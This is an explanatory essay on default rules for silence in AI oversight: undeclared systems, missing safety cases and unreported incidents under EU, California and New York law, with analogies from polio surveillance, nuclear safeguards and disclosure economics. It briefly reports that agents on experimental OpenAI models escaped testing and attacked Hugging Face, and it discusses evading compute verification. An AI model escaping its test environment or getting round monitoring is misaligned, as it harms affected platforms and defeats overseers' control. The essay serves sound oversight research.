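# Default rules for silence in AI oversight: undeclared systems, missing safety cases and unreported incidents

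## Why there is always a rule for silence

Most oversight of AI depends on statements that the overseen companies write themselves. Governments, standards bodies and independent watchdogs ask the companies that build AI systems (developers) and those that put them to use (deployers) what a system is, why it is safe enough and what has gone wrong with it. A *declaration* is any such statement, whether a law requires it or an overseer invites it. *Silence* is the absence of a declaration that the overseer had reason to expect, whatever the cause. A *default rule* is what the overseer assumes or does in response to silence.

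Suppose two developers have similar systems. Over a year, one reports three faults to its overseer and the other reports nothing. The overseer examines the faults, judges that each breached a requirement, and records each judgement in its register as a *finding*. If someone then ranks the developers by fewest findings, the one that reported nothing comes first, with zero.

That zero carries almost no information, because the silent developer may have had no faults, the same three, or thirty. The evidence for findings in this register comes from declarations, so a developer that declares nothing cannot have a finding, however badly its systems behave.

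The overseer never decided to trust the silent developer. It had no rule for blank entries, so a blank counted as zero faults in its total. Refusing to rank the two developers would not help much. While the overseer waits, the silent developer's systems stay on the market and its staff answer no questions, just as if it had a clean record. An overseer that ignores silence is therefore already applying a default rule, and a generous one. That rule may even be right if the stakes are low and following up every blank would take more effort than it is worth, but someone should choose it deliberately and be able to explain why.

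Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, providers must notify the European Commission of models that meet a condition for "systemic risk" (roughly, models capable enough to do harm on a large scale), and the Commission publishes a list of such models. If it becomes aware of one that nobody reported, it may designate the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of that provision. Until the Commission learns of an undeclared model and chooses to designate it, the model is missing from the list, just as a model that poses no systemic risk would be.

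### Five causes of silence

The simplest cause of silence is that the developer has nothing to declare, because its model falls below the threshold or no incident happened. This is presumably the most common reason a developer reports no incidents, so an overseer cannot treat every silence as a sign of guilt.

A developer may also be silent because it failed to look for problems. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California later sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is true, OpenAI could not have reported the attack while it was going on.

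Legal wording can make not looking rather comfortable. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the 15 days run from "discovering" it. Large developers also owe the state a regular summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Both phrases are in the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. A company with no monitoring never starts the clock, and a company that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. (It may then be in breach of its own published safety framework, which has to cover internal use, but somebody would have to notice.)

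Another developer looks for problems, finds one and withholds it. This developer has the most to lose from disclosure, so it is the least likely to disclose voluntarily.

A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't know a duty applies, a less sinister reason that is easy to underrate. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer could start below that threshold and cross it months later without anyone at the company calculating the new total. The heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual gross revenue, including that of affiliates, so a merger can trigger them without any change to the model.

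Finally, a developer may know about the duty but judge that it does not apply. Sometimes it will be right and have nothing to declare. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*; the law's list of reportable incidents is mostly limited to those involving death, injury or catastrophic damage. But if the developer is wrong, it is hiding a breach, perhaps in good faith, and the overseer never sees its reasoning.

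### Why the overseer usually cannot tell them apart

All five causes result in no entry in the register. The facts that would distinguish them are inside the company: how much computing power it used, what its monitoring logs contain, whether a risk assessment exists in draft, and what its lawyers advised.

California's legislature recognized part of this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Better definitions would help with developers that do not know of the duty or wrongly think it does not apply to them, but they would not show whether a silent developer failed to look or withheld what it found.

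A dispute from September 2026 illustrates how little an outsider can infer from silence. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models. The missing documents alone are consistent with several explanations, each of which would call for a different response from a regulator. OpenAI might not have done the assessments, might have done them but withheld them, or might have read its commitment as not applying to these releases.

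Investigation does not always establish why a developer stayed silent. In the Hugging Face case, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. Ignoring a sign is a different failing from missing it, and the state's complaint leaves both possibilities open. An overseer also cannot simply rely on the developer's explanation, because a developer that withheld something has an incentive to claim it never noticed.

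The overseer can still hear from somebody else, as OpenAI itself did from Hugging Face. California's reporting portal takes incident reports from the public as well as from developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from Cal OES, the state emergency office that runs the portal. The overseer can also ask the company directly. Once a regulator has written to a company, the company can no longer say it did not know of the duty. If the law penalises unanswered requests, continued silence then becomes a breach in its own right, whatever the reason for the original silence.

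An overseer could also ask for *nil reports*, explicit statements that there is nothing to report. A nil report puts the company's claim on record, though it does not prove that nothing happened. A company that has to sign one every quarter also has a reason to check first. SB 53 does not require nil reports on incidents, and neither does New York's similar law, the RAISE Act.

The public has less information than the regulator. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027. A journalist or customer therefore cannot tell a developer that filed three reports from one that filed none.

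### The four defaults

Since the overseer rarely knows the cause, it needs a rule that works without knowing it. There are four basic options, and each treats the two developers from the beginning differently:

- With a *favourable default*, the overseer reads silence as nothing to declare or nothing wrong, so the silent developer keeps its zero and ranks above the developer that reported three faults.
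- With an *undetermined default*, the overseer records silence as a separate result, neither pass nor fail, so the candid developer keeps its three findings and the silent one has no score to boast of.
- With an *adverse default*, the overseer judges the silent developer as if the strictest claim or the worst plausible facts applied, so it ranks below the candid developer whenever those facts are worse than three reported faults.
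- With a *halting default*, the silent developer may not start or continue the activity until it makes the declaration, while the candid developer carries on and deals with its three findings.

The undetermined default lasts only as long as everyone who uses the register keeps the blanks visible. If an analyst drops the rows without data, or adds up findings without counting the gaps, the silent developer is in effect treated as having no findings, and the default is favourable again. The adverse and halting defaults do not have this weakness, but they burden a developer that had nothing to declare as much as one that concealed something, unless the innocent developer can easily say so. A halting default also needs an overseer that knows the activity is going on and has the power to stop it.

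An overseer can combine these rules over time. It might record a missing document as undetermined on the day after the deadline, send a request, and move to an adverse judgement if no answer comes within a month. It can also reasonably use different rules for different declarations, because the effects of a missing declaration depend on its type.

### Status, safety case, incident

Three kinds of declaration matter most in AI oversight. A *status* declaration describes what a system is, such as whether its training passed a legal threshold, or whether an AI agent's safeguards block forbidden actions or only record them. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An *incident* declaration reports that something went wrong.

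A missing status declaration tends to hide a missing safety case and missing incident reports. If the overseer does not know that a model is above the threshold, it does not expect these documents, so it does not notice when none arrive.

A safety case, or whatever document a law accepts in its place, is usually due at a visible moment. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at the same time as they release a model. Because the release is public, anyone can check whether the summaries are there, which is how the Midas Project could raise its complaint. A model that the company uses only internally has no public release to prompt that check. Incidents follow no schedule, and most weeks should pass without one, so silence is normal and there is no set date when a missing report would make the overseer suspicious.

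### Who must declare what under three current laws

**The EU AI Act** has a chapter on general-purpose models, which are versatile models that other products build on. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source models. A provider whose model meets the systemic-risk condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires that provider to evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under the European Commission's *Article 101* it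 also applies to providers that fail to answer a request for information. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the fining power since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the duties start on 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's FAQ (2025).

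**California's SB 53** has been in force since 1 January 2026. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, add risk-assessment summaries to their transparency reports, and send the office confidential summaries about internal use, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). Legislators had cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. More rules may follow, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI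 safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, borrows most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The clock can start before the developer reaches a firm conclusion, once it has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York also comes close to a halting default. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate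 a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. But the statement covers little more than identity, ownership and contact details, and the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for companies with revenues above $500 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

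In California and New York, a company that trains a frontier model must still produce transparency reports and incident reports if it falls below the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. But the main penalty clauses in both states' laws name only large frontier developers, so they provide no fine if a smaller company says nothing. The default for silence therefore favours the smaller company financially.

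## How to find out who has not declared

An overseer can apply a default rule only if it notices that someone has not declared. To notice this, it needs an *expected population*, the full list or count of those who should have declared. The expected population has to come from a source other than the declarations, because a list of developers compiled from the reports a regulator receives will include only developers who have reported.

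Once it has the list, the overseer checks off the declarations it has received and records the number missing next to its findings. "No findings" means much more when 40 of 40 developers have declared than when 12 of 40 have. Getting the list is usually the hard part, but people also forget to make the comparison when they already have the list.

### A release gate that skipped its own checks

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes this mistake in a release gate, an automatic check that new software must pass before it ships. The gate tested software that scanned stored sensor readings for certain conditions. Its test cases included two that checked for false alarms and eight that checked for consistency.

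On one run, a database that some of the tests needed was not ready. Every test that used it hit an error, and the gate marked those tests as unavailable. Neither of the false-alarm checks ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate passed the software, and it took only 48 seconds because much of the testing never happened.

For false alarms, the gate counted failures only among the tests that had produced a result. None had, so it counted zero failures and passed the software. For consistency, it combined the completed results into one answer and failed the software only if that answer was "false", so the two missing tests had no effect. Even if all eight had been missing, the answer would have been a placeholder meaning "no answer" rather than "false", and the gate would still have passed the software.

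In both calculations, the gate first discarded the tests that had not run, then counted the rest. The test definitions implied how many tests to expect, but nobody had programmed the gate to check that number. It kept passing builds this way for about two weeks.

The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", alongside pass and violation. The new gate calculates the expected number of tests from the definitions, so the number rises automatically when someone adds a test, and it prints how many ran next to how many should have. It also requires the combined answer to be "true", whereas the old gate accepted anything except "false". The next build failed with the same six-of-eight result that had passed for two weeks. It passed again only after the engineers fixed the gaps and every expected test ran.

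Compared with the four defaults for AI oversight, the repaired gate combines two steps. It records missing data as undetermined, then halts the release until the data arrives. A regulator without the power to halt releases can still record missing data this way.

A regulator can also copy one of Jeon's tests, which feeds the rule an input in which nothing runs. The regulator would work out what its register would show if no developer declared anything. If it would show an industry with no problems, the register has a favourable default, whatever its designers intended.

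The repair did not improve the tests themselves. Separate work later found a detector that was still triggering by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the new gate would not have flagged it. An overseer that counts documents has the same limitation, because a complete set of safety cases may still contain bad ones.

The evidence is one author's account of an anonymised system that readers cannot inspect. Jeon did not check whether every rule in the gate had the same flaw. The paper adds eight related cases, two of them from public software projects, but Jeon found both while looking for the pattern and did not count the projects that turned out to be fine. So the paper explains how this failure happens but not how common it is.

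Jeon also admits to repeating the mistake. A tool Jeon wrote to scan files for confidential terms left deleted files out of its total, so it reported checking three files out of three when there had been four changes. Comparing a count with an expected total can't reveal missing items if the same filter has removed them from both.

### Counting the missing training-data summaries

An outside watchdog rarely has anything as convenient as a set of test definitions. Under the EU AI Act, for example, each provider chooses where to publish its summary of training content. There is no registry, so finding out who has published one is "itself a research question", according to Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries.

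Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had to build a list by hand. They first searched the web, model repositories, legal pages and technical reports for summaries from six prominent providers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and found none. They then used the European Open Source AI Index to find more models and providers. By 20 January 2026 they had four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one but was not labelled as one.

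Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its power to fine, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, of which the lab had evaluated 38. The lab thought another 20 models should have had summaries but did not. It excluded models whose providers have until August 2027 to publish them.

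"Missing" here means that the lab believes a model needs a summary but could not find one. This does not prove a breach. The summary may be on an obscure page, and the lab says it found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries more or less by accident. Another model's summary may also cover the model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a separate one if Sol is built on Luna. The lab may also have misjudged whether the duty applies, and it calls its analysis preliminary.

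The 39 are documents and the 20 are models, and one document can cover several models. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss project, covers four. Adding the two figures therefore doesn't show that a third of models are in breach.

The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries found and 46 missing. Companies have released more models in the meantime, and the lab has presumably looked at more of them, so the rise in missing summaries doesn't show that compliance is getting worse.

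The expected list also has a gap. In August the lab complained that it could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies with notable recent models. The later tally includes no model from Moonshot or Alibaba, either as published or as missing. Perhaps the lab has not yet decided whether the two companies have to publish summaries. Even so, a ranking by number of missing summaries would put Moonshot, with zero, well ahead of Google, with 14.

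### Recording a search that found nothing

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) also wrote down in advance what would count as a proper search. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, they looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in nineteen countries and the EU. They wanted to report the absence of a rule as a finding because, they argue, earlier surveys did not distinguish countries that had considered a duty and rejected it from countries that nobody had examined.

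The team recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a complete search. The researcher had to search the official gazettes, statute databases, decrees and guidance, using the same terms everywhere, whether or not anyone expected to find something. An outside expert then had to review the results and identify no omissions. If the team could not finish the search or was not satisfied with it, they recorded "coverage uncertain" and investigated further.

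Even a confirmed absence means only that the search found no rule, and the researchers state that one might still exist. They excluded defence and national security because governments often do not publish their rules in these areas, and a search of public records cannot show whether an unpublished rule exists.

These were searches for laws, which governments mostly want people to find. A document that a company is hiding is harder to find. But an AI overseer could keep the same kind of record, listing the places searched, the search terms, the date and the name of whoever checked the work. Before recording a company as silent, it could also send the company the result and ask for a correction. If the company later objects, the overseer can use the record to defend calling the document "missing".

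### What a nil report is worth

Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to write "not applicable" in any part of the form that does not apply to them, which is a small version of a nil report. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) relies on a much larger version, known in public health as *zero reporting*.

GPEI's *Global guidelines for acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* (2023) requires designated hospitals and clinics to file a regular report, usually every week, and to enter "0" if they saw no cases. These sites are the population expected to report. Health authorities calculate the percentage that reported and the percentage that reported on time, and they follow up with sites that repeatedly fail to report. To meet the certification standard in GPEI's *Surveillance Indicators*, a country must receive at least 80% of the expected reports on time, including reports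 of zero cases.

Without such a rule, blanks cause errors in both directions. Health officials who read every blank as a zero will underestimate the amount of disease, and those who treat true zeros as missing will make reporting look worse than it is, according to *From test result to surveillance record*, a review of malaria data in Africa. The review also shows that reporting completeness can look high when the list of facilities expected to report is incomplete. In Senegal, completeness reached 97.5% in 2017, yet only 15.3% of private facilities used the reporting system.

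In Lebanon, a designated person at each hospital searches the wards before filling in the weekly form, according to *Converting the existing disease surveillance from a paper-based to an electronic-based system*. The form includes that person's name and contact details.

An overseer can infer more from a report of zero cases if the reporter looked hard for them. *Freedom from infection*, a study of malaria surveillance, compares clinics that all reported zero cases. One tested many patients every month, and the study's model estimated a close to 100% chance that its area was free of malaria. Another saw an average of 337 fever patients a month but tested only one or two people. The model's estimates for that clinic's area were as high as 150 infections per 10,000 people.

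A simplified formula shows why. Let *p* be the chance, before any report, that there is a problem, and let *s* be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. After an honest report of zero, the probability that there is no problem is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *ps*). If *p* is 50% and the search would find nine problems in ten, an honest report of zero raises that probability from 50% to 91%. If the search would find only one in ten, the probability rises to 53%. An AI company's nil report should therefore describe the search behind it, including which systems and logs the company examined.

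Polio surveillance has another check, a minimum expected number of reports. Sites report every case of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness in a child, whatever the cause. Several conditions other than polio produce it, so a working system should find at least one case a year per 100,000 children under 15 even where there is no polio. A region with two million children in that age group should report at least 20. If every site there files zeros all year, the authorities know something is wrong with the reporting. Nobody has a comparable background rate for serious AI incidents. An overseer might get closer to one by asking for reports of milder, more common events, such as an agent's blocked attempts to leave its test environment.

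Outside checks are still necessary because a report of zero cases can be false. Under GPEI's guidelines, public health staff visit important hospitals every week and read the patient registers themselves, looking for symptoms in case the doctor made a different diagnosis. The checklist in GPEI's *Strengthening Polio Surveillance during a Poliovirus Outbreak* (2026) also combines routine reports with searches for unreported cases.

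An overseer can measure what its reporters miss by searching the underlying records. When part of Sichuan, in China, introduced zero reporting in June 2019, officials also searched 31.6 million medical records going back to 2016. They found 289 cases of paralysis, of which doctors had already reported 279, according to *Analysis of a Sabin-Strain Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine Response*. None of the ten unreported patients had polio. Nearly all the records were older than the zero-reporting rule, so the search is weak evidence of whether the rule helped.

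Sending a nil report is cheap. Text-message reporting systems cost about $0.53 per health facility per week in Uganda (*Use of an Innovative, Affordable, and Open-Source Short Message Service–Based Tool*), $1 to $1.50 per weekly report in Togo (*Case study of Argus in Togo*) and $17.20 per facility per week in the Central African Republic (*SMS-based smartphone application for disease surveillance has doubled completeness and timeliness*). These figures mostly cover communications and leave out the time staff spend looking for cases.

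Getting people to keep reporting is harder. Togo's facilities sent 76% of their reports over almost three years. Daily zero reporting for Ebola in three West African countries averaged between 53% and 68%, and seemed to decline over time, according to *Surveillance Training for Ebola Preparedness in Côte d’Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, and Mali*. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer reporters to follow up with, but the companies would spend more on each report, mostly on engineers to search the logs and lawyers to read the statement before anyone signs it.

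### When no list exists

Sometimes nobody outside a company can draw up the list. Under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, for instance, employers largely decide for themselves whether they are covered.

AI systems that a company uses only internally are even harder to find. Regulators cannot reliably tell which ones exist, what they can do or how staff use them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). The paper reviewed the rules as of January 2026 and found that California's SB 53 did not require developers to register, while New York's RAISE Act required them to register themselves but not their internal systems. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask.

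If the regulator knows who the developer is, it can ask the developer to list its internal systems or state explicitly that it has none. To check that list, the regulator needs an independent total to compare it with. Computing power is probably the best total to use, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how states might check each other's compliance with such agreements. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips were genuine and within the rules, and look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres.

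Inspectors could estimate the total computing done in a known data centre from measurements such as power use, then subtract the computing used by the jobs that the operator had declared. If the declared jobs made up only 70% of the total, the operator would have to explain the other 30%.

A search for hidden data centres can start with the number of chips in the world. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15%. Most of the rest are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrated on sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. The search gets harder if an agreement also covers smaller sites, because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to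 check. If governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Clearest view of what the chips do | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
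| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data moving between chips and compare it with declared uses | Could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted machines rerun samples of the declared work | Could work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
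| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Fairly simple and available now | Depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple, with precedents | Some people can lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | A state may be able to do it alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify |

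Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could provide assurance on its own once fully built, so that the whole system would not fail if one layer did. This is still a research plan, because many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until there is much more progress.

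A monitoring device also cannot find a building that nobody knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes monitoring the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, explicitly excludes undeclared computing. People may be more useful, because a large data centre needs researchers, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments interview such people and run sting operations against anyone trying to set up an unmonitored cluster.

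Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with hidden sites, and they word their conclusions according to what they have been able to check. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 137 states under both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For 75 of these states, it concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it concluded only that *declared* material did, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity. Another 31 states had no Additional Protocol and also received only the narrower conclusion, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

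The IAEA can decline to reach a conclusion about a state without accusing it of anything. Some states with very little nuclear material still follow old rules that limit inspections, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* puts their number at fifteen.

An AI regulator could easily adopt this wording. If it has reviewed only documents that companies submitted, it can say that the declared systems met the requirements and leave open whether there are others. It would also need to consider undeclared production at a declared facility, which the IAEA (2025) lists as a separate risk. The AI equivalent is a secret training run in a data centre that inspectors already visit.

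Finding something undeclared may not settle the matter quickly. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concerns three sites that the agency believes were part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Some two decades later, Iran had still not given a technically credible explanation for the undeclared material and activities there. The IAEA has said it cannot give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps to resolve such issues. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, or make the refusal a violation. Inspectors could then act when a search is obstructed, without first finding the hidden data centre.

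## When staying silent costs less than declaring

Once an overseer can see who has not declared, the overseer's default rule starts to affect what companies do. A company that knows it must declare and has bad news to report will compare the consequences of declaring with those of staying silent.

Declaring costs *c*, the expense of preparing the declaration, plus *F*, the consequences of what it reveals, such as a fine, a delayed release or lost customers. Silence costs nothing unless the overseer notices it. If *q* is the chance that the overseer notices, and *A* is everything the default rule then imposes, silence costs *q* × *A* on average. So silence pays when:

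*q* × *A* < *c* + *F*

Suppose *c* is 2 and *F* is 10, in any unit of money, so declaring costs 12. If the overseer has a one-in-four chance of noticing the silence, the default must impose a penalty above 48 to make silence the worse choice. If the overseer has a complete register and always notices, any penalty above 12 is enough. Completing the register therefore deters silence as much as quadrupling the penalty would. This is useful because large penalties are hard to enact, as the tenfold cuts in California and New York showed.

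The penalty can be less than *A*, because an overseer that notices a silence will usually demand the missing declaration, and making it late still costs the company 12. That leaves 36 of the 48 for the penalty. With a complete register, the demand alone would cancel the gain from silence, apart from the time gained. That time can be worth a lot to a company about to release a product or sell shares, so the default should still add a penalty for lateness.

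For a company with nothing to hide, *F* is zero, so declaring costs only 2. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, it will declare once *A* exceeds 8. A default of 20 would therefore get innocent companies to declare, while those with bad news would stay silent. That default is still useful because the overseer can then treat silence as a warning sign and has fewer silent companies to investigate, which raises *q* for each of them.

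### What the legal maximums are worth

Under SB 53, staying silent could cost a developer less than declaring a problem. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a developer with a one in four chance of getting caught faces an expected penalty of at most $250,000. The smallest developers that the penalty covers have revenue just above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If declaring a problem would cost such a developer one day's revenue, it would lose more by declaring than by staying silent and paying the maximum fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

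The EU's maximum fine for large providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' worth. If the chance of detection is one in four, the expected fine is less than three days' turnover. A serious delay to a major model could easily cost more.

These sums leave out some of *A*, because a company may commit several violations, and customers or courts may also punish it for silence. But the figures are maximums, and a first offender might pay much less.

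A small penalty can be enough if there is little to hide. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement may work, because the statement requires so little information that *c* is small and *F* is close to zero for most companies. The state's public list of filers will also make it easy to notice when a well-known developer hasn't filed.

The number of EU training-data summaries that researchers found rose from four in January 2026 to 39 just after the Commission gained its power to fine, which is consistent with companies responding to penalties. But by then the researchers had also spent longer looking and companies had released more models, so the prospect of fines may explain only part of the rise.

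### Why a lie has to cost more than silence

A company can also declare something false. To keep companies honest, a rule should leave them best off if they declare honestly, worse off if they stay silent and worst off if they make a false declaration.

Comparisons between declaring and staying silent have to assume a company with the same facts. If customers of the developer with three faults, described earlier, would care about three findings but not about an "undetermined" entry, the developer does better by staying silent. An "undetermined" default keeps the register accurate, but it may not get anyone to declare unless that status has unpleasant consequences.

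A false declaration costs *c* to prepare, plus *r* × *P*, where *r* is the chance that the overseer discovers the lie and *P* is the penalty for it. Suppose the overseer has a complete register and has set *A* at 13. Honesty costs the company 12 and silence costs 13, so declaring honestly is better for it than staying silent. But if the overseer would discover only one lie in ten and the penalty is 50, lying costs 2 + 5 = 7, which is less than either. A company that stayed silent before the register was improved would now file a false declaration.

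Honesty costs less than lying only if *P* exceeds 100, and lying costs more than silence only if *P* exceeds 110. Honesty already costs the least once *P* passes 100, but the higher threshold matters for companies with worse secrets. If declaring would bring a company consequences of 30, honesty costs it 32, which is more than lying or silence. If *P* is 105, lying costs it 12.5 and silence 13, so it lies. If *P* is 120, lying costs 14, so it stays silent. Silence is better for the overseer because a gap in the register prompts questions that a false all-clear would tend to end.

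Lies are also usually harder to discover than gaps, because anyone with a list can find a missing document, but finding a false one requires checking the facts behind it. So *r* will tend to be lower than *q*, and the penalty for lying has to be correspondingly larger.

The overseer can also reduce the cost of declaring. A shorter form reduces *c*, and leniency for companies that report themselves reduces *F*, which matters most for incidents. If the overseer has a one in four chance of noticing silence, each unit it cuts from the cost of declaring lowers the penalty needed to deter silence by four units.

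### The case for leaving it to the market

Economists have a well-known argument that default rules for silence should be unnecessary. If readers are suspicious enough to assume the worst about any company that stays silent, companies will disclose everything voluntarily.

Suppose three developers have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Customers know the three scores but not which developer got which. Each developer wants customers to think its score is as high as possible, and none of them can lie.

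If all three developers stay silent, customers assume each scored the average, 60. The developer that scored 90 would look better by publishing its score, so it does. Customers now know that the two silent developers average 45, so the one that scored 60 publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last developer scored 30, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

This process is called *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller can either label a box truthfully or leave it blank. Buyers who see a box labelled "at least six apples" should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. They should expect an unlabelled box to be empty. The economist Paul Milgrom published a similar argument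 the same year.

Grossman thought the result fairly obvious when many sellers compete, since a good seller will want to stand apart from the bad ones. More surprisingly, it also holds for a seller with no competitors. This is relevant to AI, where a developer may for a time be the only one with a certain capability.

In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because buyers already apply an adverse default. They assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and the seller, knowing this, discloses everything.

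### Why silent companies get away with it

Unravelling depends on conditions that AI oversight often fails to meet. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that when outsiders are not sure whether a company has the information at all, companies with bad news can stay silent and pass for companies that have nothing to disclose.

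Suppose there are now six developers. Three have tested their models, which scored 90, 60 and 30. The other three have not tested theirs, but the true quality of those models is also 90, 60 and 30. The developers that scored 90 and 60 publish their results. That leaves four silent developers, one with a bad result and three with no result, and the average quality of their models is 52.5. The developer that scored 30 therefore looks like a 52.5 and benefits from staying silent.

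When more developers test, those that stay silent about bad results are harder to mistake for untested ones. In an example with thirty developers, 27 have tested, nine with each score, and the three untested ones again have one model of each quality. The nine with bad results are now silent alongside only three untested developers, so the average for silent developers drops to 37.5. An overseer can make silence less attractive without any penalty by establishing which companies have run the tests.

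The burden of disclosure also has to be small. If publishing a score were as bad for each of the three developers as losing 20 points, the developer with 90 would still publish. The developer with 60 would stay silent, because publishing would raise its apparent score by only 15 points, from 45 to 60. The developer with 30 would then continue to pass for a 45.

Part of the burden of declaring is explaining things to the reader. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers and might have to teach a patient four years of medical school to explain the contribution properly. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify that. A developer faces a similar choice between a technical report that few people can follow and a statement that its model is safe.

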